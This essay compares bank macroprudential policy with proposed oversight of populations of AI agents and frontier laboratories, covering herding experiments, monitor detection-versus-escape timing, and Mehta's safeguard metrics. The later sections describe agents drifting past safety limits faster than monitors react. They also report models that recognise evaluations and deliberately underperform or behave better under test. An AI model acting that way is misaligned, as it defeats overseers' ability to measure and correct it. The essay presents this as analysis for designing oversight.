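### Does uncertainty call for a smaller buffer?

An old result in economics seems to favour caution. In 1967 the economist William Brainard showed that officials who are unsure how strongly a tool works should use it less. Bahaj and Foulis (2016), in *Macroprudential policy under uncertainty*, apply the result to bank capital. In their model the stability of the financial system, x, depends on the size of the buffer, k:

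x = b × k + u

Here b is the effect of each point of buffer, and u is everything else that affects stability. Officials know only the average value of b, written b̄, and its variance, σ². They want x to be as close as possible to a target, x*, and they count a miss in either direction as equally bad. Leaving aside the cost of changing the buffer, and taking u to be zero on average, the best choice is:

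k = b̄ × x* / (b̄² + σ²)

Suppose the target is 2 units and each percentage point of buffer adds 1 unit on average. If officials are certain of that effect, they should require a 2% buffer. If the standard deviation of the effect is 0.5, the formula gives 2 / 1.25, or 1.6%. If the standard deviation is 1, they should require only 1%.

The larger a buffer is, the more uncertain its effect. If each percentage point of buffer has an average effect of 1 unit, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then a 2% buffer hits a target of 2 units on average but typically misses by 1 unit. A 1.6% buffer falls 0.4 units short on average, but the standard deviation of its effect is 0.8 units instead of 1, which lowers the average squared miss from 1 to 0.8.

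The variance of u doesn't appear in the formula, so uncertainty about the state of the financial system gives officials no reason to do less, provided it is unrelated to uncertainty about the tool's effect. They should act on their best estimate. Most of the knowledge critique concerns u, because critics argue that officials cannot tell how dangerous a boom is. Brainard's result therefore gives critics less support than they might expect.

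Bahaj and Foulis, who were at the Bank of England, describe four situations in which uncertainty can justify a stronger policy. The most important arises when too little stability is much worse than too much. Suppose each point of capital that banks lack in a crisis costs the economy £10 billion, and each point they turn out not to need costs £1 billion. If officials know that banks will need 2%, they should require 2%. If they think banks are equally likely to need 1% or 3%, a 2% buffer costs £5.5 billion on average and a 3% buffer only £1 billion. If they think banks are equally likely to need zero or 4%, they should require 4%. The average need is 2% in all three cases, but the best buffer rises as officials become less sure.

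Officials may also be unable to estimate the odds of a crisis. They might then prepare for the worst case, which grows more severe as they become less certain. To do this, *Uncertainty is no excuse for not using macroprudential tools* (Foulis and Bahaj, 2016) suggests paying most attention to the indicators that show the most danger. A committee that did so could no longer use one calm indicator out of 18 as a reason to wait.

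The third argument, and the weakest of the four, is that officials learn how a tool works by using it. Foulis and Bahaj admit that a committee would struggle to tell banks it was raising their capital requirements to see what would happen, and some of the research they cite found little benefit from such experiments.

The last concerns what banks infer from a change in the buffer. Banks that take an increase as a warning become more careful on their own. But if they think the committee may simply dislike risk, they pay less attention, and the committee has to raise the buffer further to get the same result. A buffer that stays at 2% in all ordinary years gives no such warning, but it also avoids the alarm that European policymakers feared a sudden increase might cause.

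These arguments show that ignorance doesn't automatically justify caution, but caution can still be right. In the example, the case for a larger buffer would disappear if unneeded capital cost £10 billion a point and missing capital cost £1 billion. Bahaj and Foulis also found that even a strong dislike of crises leads to a more active policy only if the tool works well enough on average.

### Much more capital, all the time

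If too little capital does so much more harm than too much, it isn't obvious why banks should hold only another 1 or 2%. In *Macroprudential Policy, Leverage, and Bailouts*, Malz (2019) argues for much higher capital requirements instead of a large set of macroprudential tools, because he thinks those tools require officials to know and control more than they realistically can. Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig made the case for far more bank capital to a wider audience in *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013).

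Malz traces the problem to public guarantees. In 2016 the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond estimated that the American government explicitly or implicitly guaranteed 79% of banks' liabilities. Lenders who expect a rescue will fund a heavily indebted bank cheaply, so banks borrow too much, and regulators then add rules to counteract this. Governments cannot credibly promise to stop rescuing banks while so many would fail in a crisis. Malz would therefore have banks hold more capital first, then withdraw the guarantees gradually.

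The American proposals he discusses would require far more capital than any neutral rate. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis recommended capital of 23.5% of risk-weighted assets for large banks, rising to 38% for those that remained a danger to the system. A Senate bill would have required capital of 15% of total assets, and a House bill 10%. Such levels would not be new, since ratios near 50% were not unusual in the nineteenth century.

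Banks object that capital is expensive. Suppose a bank gets 5% of its funding from shareholders, who expect a return of 15%, and the rest from lenders at 4%. Its funding costs 4.55% on average. If shareholders provide 10% instead and still expect 15%, the average rises to 5.1%, and borrowers may have to pay the difference.

But shareholders in the safer bank bear less risk for each pound they invest, so they should accept a lower return. If they accept 9.5%, the average cost is 4.55% again. In practice the offset is incomplete, partly because banks can deduct interest from their taxable profits but not dividends. Malz cites estimates that the effect on lending costs is small even if shareholders' expected return does not fall at all. The estimates that Edge and Meisenzahl used also suggest a small effect.

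Some of the cost to the bank is also not a cost to the public. If a bank pays more tax because it borrows less, the government receives the money. If it loses a subsidy that came from an expected rescue, taxpayers carry less risk.

A more academic objection is that debt keeps bankers careful, because lenders who can withdraw their money have a reason to watch what the bank does with it. Malz replies that lenders who expect a rescue have little reason to watch, and that outsiders can hardly understand the largest banks anyway. This seems right for the guaranteed part of a bank's debt, but less certain for the rest.

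The proposal's main weakness here is that a fixed minimum cannot be released. Suppose a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets has exactly the £23.5 billion of capital that the Minneapolis plan requires, and loses £1 billion. Its remaining capital supports only about £95.7 billion of assets, so it has to shed about £4.3 billion. A bank with an 11% requirement would have to shed more than twice as much, about £9 billion, after the same loss, because each pound of lost capital had supported more assets. Nobody would doubt the first bank's solvency, either. High capital therefore reduces forced selling but does not end it, and authorities could reduce it further by making part of the requirement releasable.

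Moving to such levels would also need care. If this bank started at 10%, it would have to find another £13.5 billion, and it might cut lending sharply if it had only a year or two to do so.

### What officials still have to know

Neither approach removes the need for judgement. An authority with a neutral rate has to decide when risks are, in the Basel Committee's words, "neither subdued nor elevated". Britain applies its neutral rate when its indicators are around their long-term average. Spain sorts risk into low, standard and high with the help of 16 indicators. Both methods still involve reading the cycle, but a mistake matters less because an authority that takes an early boom for a normal year still has a buffer of 1 or 2%, whereas under the old approach it might have had none.

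The Bank of England's analysis suggests that Britain would have needed a countercyclical buffer of 3.5 to 5% in 2007 for banks to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. A neutral rate of 2% would have covered roughly half of that. To close the gap, the committee would have had to recognise the boom and raise the rate well above 2.5%, a level no authority had exceeded by late 2024. The neutral rate therefore answers the critics well for shocks like the pandemic but only partly for a credit boom.

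Fixed capital at the Minneapolis level would cover the whole amount without anyone having to recognise the boom. But someone still has to choose the level, which Malz concedes depends on "modeling, educated guesswork, and historical comparisons". He also accepts that a simple ratio of capital to total assets discourages some very safe business, such as short-term lending against government bonds. An error in the level would last for years, though officials would have longer to study the level than they have to judge a boom.

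A standing requirement also needs political defenders. It spares officials the unpopular decision to tighten in a boom, but banks can argue every year that it is too high, and their case becomes more persuasive during a long calm. Spain loosened its provisioning formula in such a period. In November 2026, Britain proposed lower capital requirements for normal times but kept the neutral rate at 2%. According to Newsquawk's *ECB Paper*, the ECB's Governing Council has asked national authorities to maintain banks' current resilience and also supports simpler rules. These aims may sometimes conflict.

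Finally, officials have to decide when to release a buffer and when to rebuild it. Deciding when to release is easy in a sudden collapse, as in March 2020, but harder in a slow decline. Hong Kong halved its buffer to 0.5% in October 2024 to support a weak economy, and authorities have little other experience of cutting a buffer below a neutral rate. If officials release buffers too readily, they may have nothing left to release when losses arrive.

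Rebuilding the buffer too early could stall a recovery, so most plans are cautious. Poland would normally wait at least two years after a release before banks had to meet the neutral rate again. The Dutch central bank intends to start rebuilding as soon as it responsibly can, and then add one percentage point a year. In Britain the buffer did not return to 2% until July 2023, more than three years after the pandemic release. The committee would have had no buffer to cut if a second shock had hit in 2021.

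## What an overseer of AI agents could see, and how fast it could act

Suppose 5,000 manufacturers each buy components through an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as giving answers. The firms chose their agents separately, but almost all the agents run on one of three language models. When a rumour of a chip shortage spreads, an agent orders a month early, which is a sensible precaution for its firm. Agents that share a model tend to react alike, so thousands order early on the same afternoon. Prices jump, and the remaining agents treat the jump as confirmation of the shortage.

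Each firm has acted reasonably, as each bank did when they all sold their mortgage bonds at once. Only someone looking at all the agents together could see the danger. A system-level overseer would watch a whole population of AI agents and have the power to restrain it. Two objections to macroprudential policy would apply directly to this overseer: that officials cannot recognise the danger, and that they act too late.

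*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) illustrates the possible harm by simulating a market fall as large as the American flash crash of May 2010. With 400 trading agents whose language model tends to sell when prices drop, the fall deepens from 9.2% to 17.3%, even though nobody attacks the market or tampers with the agents.

### Who can see all the agents?

The information an overseer needs would be spread among many owners. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, sorts populations of agents by how much governance they share. A firm can inspect and stop every agent it runs itself. On a platform that several firms share, each firm controls only its own agents and relies on agreed rules for the rest. On the open internet, no authority governs all the agents. The component buyers would meet on platforms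 or the open internet, where interactions between agents can cause failures that no single firm's controls reach.

Financial supervisors have a similar difficulty in monitoring AI. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report from the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) use judgement rather than measurement to rank the features of AI that could make financial crises worse. They put the difficulty of monitoring first, ahead of dependence on a few providers and the similarity of their models. They also point out that the main developers of AI are outside financial supervisors' reach.

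The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) objects that this approach focuses on single advanced models and overlooks what can happen when many agents interact. Critics of microprudential regulation made much the same complaint about checking banks one at a time.

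Some of the concern about interacting agents rests on imagined examples. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) works through two scenarios, including an electricity grid where trading agents herd and make prices volatile. A scenario can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen or whether anyone would foresee it.

### Early signs of a herd

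*CASPIAN* (2026) proposes a way to detect attacks while they spread between agents. It notes that earlier research mostly described these cascades by their outcomes or by the fixed links between agents. Two experiments from late 2026 offer better evidence on what an overseer could see beforehand.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted a well-known experiment in which separate groups of people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. They used 168,480 agents running on 13 language models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and recommended as many of the four as it liked. For each model, 1,440 agents chose without knowing what the others had recommended, while 16 groups of 720 agents saw a running count of recommendations. In eight of those groups, the most recommended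 songs also appeared at the top of the list.

When the agents chose alone, random halves of the group favoured almost the same songs, but when they could see the counts, groups that had started out the same ended up with different hits. For 12 of the 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents, about 4% of a group, predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents choosing alone did. This held for all 13 models when popular songs topped the list. In the original experiment, 15 of 16 human groups moved back towards the songs that people liked independently. The agent groups did not do this consistently, and their average correction was close to zero when popular songs were at the top.

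An overseer that watched the first 4% of decisions could therefore often tell which way a herd was heading. It could also compare the herd with agents that had chosen alone. A bank regulator cannot do this, because nobody can observe what investors would have paid for a share if they had never seen its price rise. But the agents that chose alone show only what the agents prefer, not whether they are right. If all the component buyers share a model that overreacts to rumours, a buyer choosing alone will overreact too.

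Susceptibility varied widely between models. With popular songs at the top, GPT-5 strayed about as far from its independent choices as people had, while Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, strayed more than eight times as far. More capable models generally herded less, so the stronger models released since may do better on a task this simple. The comparison with people is loose because people listened to the songs and downloaded them, while the models read lyrics. The agents in each group also all ran on the same model and had nothing to gain or lose.

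Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tried to predict cascades before they started. They simulated networks of 1,000 agents, each of which decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. Before running the networks, they tested a single agent by asking the model 200 times whether it would share when, say, 2 of its 10 contacts had, and repeated this for other numbers up to 155 contacts. From the answers, they calculated how far each post would spread.

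The predictions closely matched the full simulations, including on the tipping point, the share of agents that must start with the post for it to reach at least half the network. In a network with a few very well-connected agents, the tipping point ranged from 5.6% to 14.7%, depending on the post.

The method failed when Baumann and Starnini ignored how many contacts each agent had and used an average response instead. An agent with 2 of 10 contacts sharing a post almost never shared it, but one with 20 of 100 did so between 20% and 94% of the time, again depending on the post. Using the average, they usually predicted too much spread. In the network with well-connected agents, they predicted that a tiny number of early sharers would set off a cascade, when it actually took between 4% and 13% of agents. For a post about gun rights on a sparse network, they made the opposite mistake and missed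 a cascade that began with 1.6% of agents and reached 73%.

So a regulator working from averages could both raise false alarms and miss crises, even if it could test the agents as often as it liked. The full method's success is also less surprising given that the agents had no memory, responded only to things the researchers had measured, and all ran on one small model. An overseer of real agents would need to know what else influences them and which agents respond to which. Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that the structure of real social networks is rarely fully known.

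Ecologists have studied another possible warning sign. A system near a tipping point tends to recover more slowly from small disturbances, so each reading looks more like the previous one. *Human Values Matter* (2026) measured the correlation between successive readings in simulated communities of language-model agents. It was 0.985 in one community and 0.958 in another whose agents lacked one of the values under study. If disturbances fade at those rates, one would take about 46 rounds to halve in the first community and 16 in the second. To be a useful warning, though, the correlation would have to rise within a single community well before that community collapsed. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) found that hive temperature gave no such warning for honey bees.

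### Detection has to outrun the harm

Even a reliable sign is useless if the harm is done before anyone can respond. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, analyse this problem mathematically. Sriram Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, though the work is preliminary and gives only their own views. In their model, monitoring can keep a misbehaving agent within a safety limit only if:

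detection time + reaction time < escape time

The escape time is how long the agent takes to drift past the limit. Like Friedman's condition for a stabilizing policy, the inequality shows how much delay an overseer can tolerate, but here that may be only seconds.

One of their examples is a trading agent whose borrowing starts to creep up. It begins 2 units below its limit and gains 0.1 units a second, so it escapes in 20 seconds. A monitor takes readings at regular intervals, and because each reading is noisy, it needs several before it can be confident that something is wrong:

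detection time = interval × (½ + ln(1/α) / D)

Here α is the tolerated level of false alarms, and D measures how much evidence each reading adds. Nagaraj and Lee set α at 0.001 and D at 0.2, which means the monitor needs about 35 readings. Stopping the agent takes another 0.05 seconds. Their formula gives these results:

| Time between readings | Detection plus reaction | Within 20 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
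| 0.1 seconds | 3.55 seconds | Yes |
| 0.5 seconds | 17.6 seconds | Only just |
| 1 second | 35 seconds | No |
| 30 seconds | 17.5 minutes | No |

A margin of two or three seconds may not be enough, because random fluctuations can push the agent past its limit early. The overseer can reduce false alarms by lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million, but this nearly doubles the delay with the fastest readings, to 7 seconds.

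The same race occurs when a behavior spreads through a whole population. Suppose ten of 5,000 component buyers start ordering early and the number doubles every 30 seconds. All 5,000 will be doing it after four and a half minutes. An overseer that can stop the spread within 90 seconds limits it to about 80 agents, but a committee that needs 15 minutes to meet would convene long after every agent had started.

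Adding monitors helps less than one might expect. If several monitors make independent errors, averaging their readings cancels out much of the noise. But monitors that rely on the same source of data share some of their errors. Nagaraj and Lee give the variance of the average reading from N monitors as:

σ² × (r + (1 − r) / N)

Here σ² is the variance of one monitor's errors and r is the correlation between the errors of any two. If r is 0.3, ten monitors reduce the variance to 37% of σ² and a thousand reduce it to just over 30%, but adding more can never bring it below 30%. An overseer would gain more from a second kind of evidence than from another hundred copies of the first monitor.

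Nagaraj and Lee apply similar reasoning to the agents. When many agents run on one model, a fault in that model can affect all of them at once. Agents can also set each other off. Suppose each failure causes half a further failure on average. One initial failure then leads to two in total, including the first. If each causes 0.9 more, the total is ten, and if each causes one or more, the total has no limit. Splitting the agents into isolated groups lowers this average. Two groups would cut an average of 1.5 to 0.75, for example, and bring the total down to four.

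This suggests an indicator for an overseer to track, but Nagaraj and Lee warn that it is hardest to estimate near the threshold, where it matters most. They also found that using different models does not fully solve the problem. If stress makes agents rely more on each other's behaviour, they can start to move together even without sharing a model. Danielsson and Shin described this endogenous risk in markets, and the song experiment suggests that language-model agents are prone to it too.

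All the parameters in these calculations are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee checked their formulas against simulations of the same model, which confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real agents behave this way. They call estimating the parameters from real systems the central open problem. The inequality is hard to dispute, since a response that arrives after the harm cannot prevent it. But nobody yet knows whether a real population of agents would give an overseer seconds, minutes or days to respond.

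### When there is no time to react

Some actions do their damage at once and cannot be reversed. An agent that sends a payment or deletes a company's only copy of a database leaves nothing for a monitor to interrupt. Nagaraj and Lee model such events as arriving at random at a constant rate, or hazard. The chance of at least one over a period T is then:

1 − exp(−hazard × T)

A hazard of 1% a month gives a chance of about 11% over a year and 45% over five years. In the model, these chances are the same with one monitor or a thousand, and with readings every second or every hour. Only lowering the hazard changes them, for example by removing the agent's ability to make the payment. If that cuts the hazard to 0.1% a month, the one-year chance falls to 1.2%.

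This result depends almost entirely on Nagaraj and Lee's explicit assumption that the event takes no time and that nothing the overseer does while the agents are running affects how likely it is. They identify an important exception. If a payment takes a minute to become final, a monitor that needs 3.55 seconds has time to stop it. They count such a delay as a form of prevention, because someone has to build it into the system beforehand, but it also makes monitoring useful again.

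The assumption is also too strong when a disaster gives warning. Suppose an agent behaves oddly for ten minutes before it sends a ruinous payment. An overseer that pauses the agent after five minutes prevents the payment, even though the payment would have been instant. If 80% of such events come with a warning and the overseer stops all of those, a hazard of 1% a month falls to 0.2%, and the chance over a year drops from 11% to about 2.4%. Nagaraj and Lee's result therefore applies only to disasters without detectable warning, and nobody has measured how common those are.

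Nagaraj and Lee also argue that AI agents have no equivalent of bank capital. Capital can cover a bank's losses because both are amounts of money, but more capital cannot restore a deleted database or retrieve leaked medical records. If they are right, an overseer of agents cannot use bank regulators' best reply to the knowledge critique, which is that a buffer required early enough works without a forecast. The argument is weaker for trading and purchasing agents, because most of the harm they do is financial and their owners could set aside money to cover it.

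### How the task compares with supervising banks

An overseer of AI agents would have some advantages that bank regulators lack, but the evidence for them is uneven:

| | Bank regulator | Overseer of AI agents | Evidence about agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Credit data about five months old | Logs of each action, possibly as it happens | Argued, with one small test |
| Reruns | Cannot repeat a boom | Can repeat a run with one thing changed | Shown for simple simulated agents |
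| Past crises | Dozens, over many decades | No comparable record | Argued |
| Time to act | Often years | Perhaps seconds or minutes | Argued, with illustrative numbers |
| Power to pause | Can release a buffer at once | Could stop agents at once | Argued |
| Coverage | Good for banks, poorer for other lenders | Agents spread over many owners | Argued |
| Stability of behaviour | Changes as banks adapt | May change with each model update | Differences between models shown |

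Detailed logs could make early recognition much easier, because an agent's log can record an order before it goes through. Nagaraj and Lee favour monitoring what agents attempt, because when a control keeps results normal, anyone who looks only at results will miss the underlying problem. The song experiment included a small test of what logs can reveal. One of its models, DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning, and all its logs from the groups that saw the counts mentioned the songs' popularity. This is evidence that popularity entered the reasoning, but it doesn't show how much popularity affected each choice.

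But a log may not contain the knowledge Hayek had in mind. One factory's agent may order early because of the rumour, and another's because a machine will soon need a spare part. If both logs record only the order, an overseer that blocks early orders stops the second factory from making a sensible purchase. Fuller logs would help, but the firms would have to hand over a lot of commercial information.

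Rerunning events largely removes the shortage of cases that limits research on banking crises. Baumann and Starnini ran 14,400 cascades in a single study. An overseer could also test a proposed rule on simulated agents before imposing it, which would partly answer Lucas's objection that people change their behaviour when policy changes. But the agents' owners might also respond to the rule, by giving the agents new instructions or switching to another model, and a simulation would miss this unless someone had thought to include it.

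More cases also help little if they leave out whatever causes real crises. Banking data are scarce, but they come from real lenders with money at stake. The simulated agents shared posts and recommended songs, and had no money, customers or long-term memory. A record of thousands of such cascades may be of little help in predicting how purchasing agents would behave in a real shortage.

The reliance on a few models makes the danger greater but the overseer's work easier. If 5,000 purchasing agents run on three models, the overseer can test three models instead of 5,000 agents. It would still have to test each model under many instructions, since Baumann and Starnini found that the same model responded differently to different posts and numbers of contacts. Their measurements took more than two million queries for each post. That may be affordable with a small model, but an overseer might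 have to repeat them after every update. Hashemi and colleagues found large differences between models, which is a good reason not to assume that old measurements still apply, though they did not compare successive versions of the same model.

The overseer's greatest advantage may be its power to pause the agents, because this lowers the cost of a false alarm. A bank that builds a buffer after a false alarm may have to hold it for years, while a mistaken pause could end within minutes. Suppose a one-minute pause costs the 5,000 manufacturers £100,000 in total and a full cascade would cost them £50 million. The overseer should then pause the agents whenever the chance of a cascade is above 0.2%, so it can act on much weaker evidence than a bank regulator would need. If the pause costs £5 million because production lines stop, the threshold rises to 10%.

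A pause could also do harm. Pausing trading agents removes buyers as well as sellers, and if owners expect a pause, they may tell their agents to finish their orders first. Banks have the same incentive to lend before a new mortgage cap takes effect. Cecchetti and colleagues recommend stronger circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far, but no one has tested how well a pause would work across thousands of agents with different owners.

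Speed also limits who can make the decision. When a bank regulator sees credit growing too fast, a committee has time to meet, argue and look at other indicators. If the component buyers' rush takes four and a half minutes to spread, no committee can decide in time whether to stop it, so somebody has to settle in advance what will trigger a pause, how long it will last and who may lift it.

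## Rules, discretion and capture in plans to oversee AI

An overseer with only minutes to react must rely on triggers set in advance, which revives the argument over rules and discretion. Mehta (2026) offers a detailed plan for such triggers in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. The plan adapts the Basel Committee's tools, including the countercyclical buffer, to the laboratories that build the most advanced AI.

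The plan covers only the systems that laboratories use internally, for research, testing and production. It would not cover the purchasing agents of 5,000 manufacturers, although Mehta suggests extending it to released products later. Mehta would start with internal use because laboratories often use their most capable models before releasing them, and the law mostly applies on release.

### Three measures of a model

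A government coordinator would collect the laboratories' reports of dangerous capabilities and security breaches and pass them to groups of experts with prepared responses. The coordinator would look for patterns across laboratories, such as the same trick defeating safeguards at two laboratories. It would also set safeguards for each model using three measures.

Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

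ECAR = C × A × R

Here C is the amount of computation used to train the model. A is its autonomy and R is its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry.

Mehta's worked example is an imaginary research agent that has about 400 users inside a laboratory and can write code into a system that feeds the laboratory's other products. With C at 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, A at 0.70 and R at 0.15, its ECAR is 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the laboratory has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the coordinator sets A and R at the top of their plausible ranges, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the ECAR to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts the agent in the strictest tier. The approach partly answers the knowledge critique, because a laboratory that hides information from officials faces tougher safeguards.

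Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) counts the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Hours count for less if the testers work for the laboratory or have limited access to the model. The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, from 0 to 1. The agent does badly on all three:

| Measure | Research agent | Illustrative threshold |
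|---|---|---|
| ECAR | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| CRTH | 588 weighted hours, from 1,680 actual hours | At least 1,000 in that tier |
| ARS | 0.62 | At least 0.75 in that tier |

The laboratory would therefore have to restrict the agent's network access and stop it from writing code into the other system until an independent audit. It could not give the agent more users or tools, and it would need further outside testing.

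The weights on testing hours create mixed incentives. An hour from the laboratory's own testers counts as 0.3, so about 1,400 more internal hours would lift the total above 1,000 without any outsider seeing the model. Mehta would make this harder by giving less weight to tests that repeat earlier work. An hour from a national safety institute counts as 0.4 in the example because the institute has limited access, but it would count in full if the laboratory gave the institute full access.

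These requirements, which Mehta calls buffers, work more like borrower limits than like bank capital. An isolated network or an audit can make a loss less likely or smaller, but if it fails, there is no reserve to absorb the loss.

### Tightening when progress speeds up

Mehta's counterpart to the credit-to-GDP gap is the Capability Surge Index. It mainly measures how fast total ECAR has recently grown at the laboratories whose failure would do the most widespread harm. It also includes progress on standard tests of AI agents and whether any model has crossed a pre-announced danger threshold. The coordinator would normally tighten safeguards at all these laboratories when the index rises quickly and relax them when progress slows.

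The coordinator must respond publicly to the index but keeps the final decision, as under the Basel Committee's guided discretion. The one exception is that a model that crosses a danger threshold can trigger tighter controls immediately.

The index would start with almost no history, because Mehta has only just proposed its main component. The nearest substitute is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compares two successive two-year periods and finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the second, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Progress on that measure accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

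The data cover about four years and include one surge, and two reasonable measures place its start six months apart. Mehta wants the coordinator to look at growth over weeks to a few quarters, so a six-month difference could determine whether it tightens at all. Nobody could work out from a single surge what rate of growth is too fast.

A more basic problem is that the scales for autonomy and reach move with the industry. Suppose two laboratories each have a model with C at 3 × 10²⁶, A at 1 and R at 0.5, for a combined ECAR of 3 × 10²⁶. One of them then doubles its model's autonomy without using more computation. Its A stays at 1 because its model now sets the top of the scale, while its rival's A drops to 0.5. Combined ECAR falls by a quarter, to 2.25 × 10²⁶, even though one model has become more autonomous and the other has not changed. If both laboratories had doubled their models' autonomy,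 the total would have stayed the same.

A moving scale, which Mehta considers appropriate for a macroprudential measure, could hide the build-up that the plan is meant to detect if every laboratory advances together. The credit-to-GDP gap has a milder form of this fault, since a long boom raises its trend. The coordinator could instead score every model against the leading system as of a fixed date and allow scores above 1. The tests of AI agents might also reveal a surge that ECAR missed, but the coordinator would then have to decide which result to rely on.

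Mehta concedes that the index cannot distinguish a genuine acceleration from a competitive race or from ideas spreading between laboratories, but replies that the credit-to-GDP gap cannot distinguish a dangerous credit boom from a harmless one either. This comparison is too generous to the index, because economists have tested the gap against decades of banking crises and know roughly how often it gives a wrong signal. The acceleration of 2024 coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. People would disagree about whether an alarm that year was justified, and there is no record of AI crises to settle it.

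Relaxing safeguards when progress slows is also harder to justify than releasing a buffer when banks are losing money. AI models do not become less capable when progress slows, so a calm year may be one in which very powerful models improve only a little. Each model would still face requirements based on its own scores. Mehta's other reason for relaxing the rules is that a system that visibly loosens in quiet periods is more likely to survive a change of government. Spain's experience supports the worry that rules may not last if they seem too strict, since officials there weakened a formula that looked excessive during a long boom.

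### Capture, coercion and gaming

Mehta lists seven ways the plan could fail. Three are compliance costs that only large laboratories can afford, countries that refuse to join, and rules so strict that they slow useful research or drive it underground. The other four are closer to the arguments about banks.

Capture is a danger when a few rich companies employ many of the people who understand the technology. Mehta would make officials wait before taking jobs at laboratories, disclose their private meetings, include several interests on the panels that write the rules, and give the coordinator its own technical experts. But the plan would also give laboratories seats on the oversight board, rotate their staff through the expert groups, and have developers help set the thresholds so that the industry accepts them. Employees could not judge reports from their own laboratories but could still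 argue for thresholds that suit all the laboratories. Excluding the laboratories would be safer only if the government could find enough expertise elsewhere.

The coordinator could itself become a threat. It might use safety reports to spy on what laboratories can do, force them to help intelligence services, or punish companies that have fallen out of political favour. A system that laboratories joined voluntarily could later come under the control of a government they would never have trusted with it. Mehta proposes limiting by law what the coordinator can collect and how it can use the information, letting laboratories challenge its decisions in court, and requiring the legislature to renew the coordinator's powers periodically.

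Under the last safeguard, the overseer's powers expire unless legislators act, so the same inaction bias that delays tightening in a boom could end the oversight altogether. Making the overseer independent of politicians may not shield it from political pressure, since Müller found that central banks' independence did little to keep elections from influencing macroprudential policy. Mehta treats abuse by the state as a basic weakness of any central coordinator, including this one.

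Laboratories might also race to reach a milestone before the rules tighten, or hide their progress. In response, Mehta proposes raising requirements gradually, auditing the laboratories and penalising false reports.

Mehta considers gaming of the three measures the most important structural problem. The latest Basel rules limit how much banks can gain by gaming their own risk models. If the standard method gives risk-weighted assets of £100 billion and a bank's own model gives £60 billion, the bank must use at least £72.5 billion. Mehta proposes something similar for ECAR, with standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach. Laboratories would publish the standard score beside their own, and outside auditors could check both.

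That should work reasonably well for facts an auditor can verify, such as which tools an agent may use. Scoring safe behaviour is harder, because a model can react to the test. Mehta cites research in which advanced models recognised evaluations and deliberately did worse on them. A model that recognises a safety test might likewise behave better during it than in ordinary use.

### Where the comparison with banking breaks down

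Auditors can check a bank's capital because its assets must equal its debts plus its capital. As Mehta points out, no such accounting identity applies to what an AI model can do, so auditors cannot check it in the same way. Markets also price a bank's risk, since lenders charge a bank more when they worry about it. This gives officials a second, imperfect estimate of the risk every day. No market continually prices the danger that a laboratory's model will misbehave. AI also advances over weeks and quarters, while credit cycles last for years, so officials overseeing AI have less time for judgement.

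The most serious difference appears after a failure. When banks run short of money in a panic, the central bank can lend to them as lender of last resort. If a misaligned AI system spreads, Mehta sees no equivalent rescue. This strengthens the case for precautions but also makes mistakes in measuring the risk more harmful.

Mehta bases an objection to the whole plan on these differences. Its measures are estimates built on other estimates, and its ratios and tiers could look rigorous without the conditions that make them work in banking, which might make people feel safer than they are.

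Mehta replies that the plan borrows the function of the Basel tools, not their exact form, and that its numbers are a starting point for pilot exercises that could prove them wrong. In these exercises, some participants would imitate an attack, such as an insider stealing a laboratory's agent, and others would respond. But the exercises would mainly measure how quickly people react and how well they share information, so they would usefully show whether the reporting system works but could hardly show whether models with a high ECAR do more harm. Until someone can test that, the safest use of the measures is to decide which models deserve closer inspection.

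### One number for the whole industry

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a simpler indicator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's case for using perplexity to compare laboratories and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, then:

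loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, while a better one that gives each a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

Laboratories could agree on limits based on this measure and others. They would not train a model past a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Mowshowitz quotes someone at METR who was not certain that perplexity was the right measure but thought it much better than computing power alone, because laboratories keep finding ways to get more from the same computation.

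Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's figures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The main drawback is that loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns to solve problems and carry out tasks.

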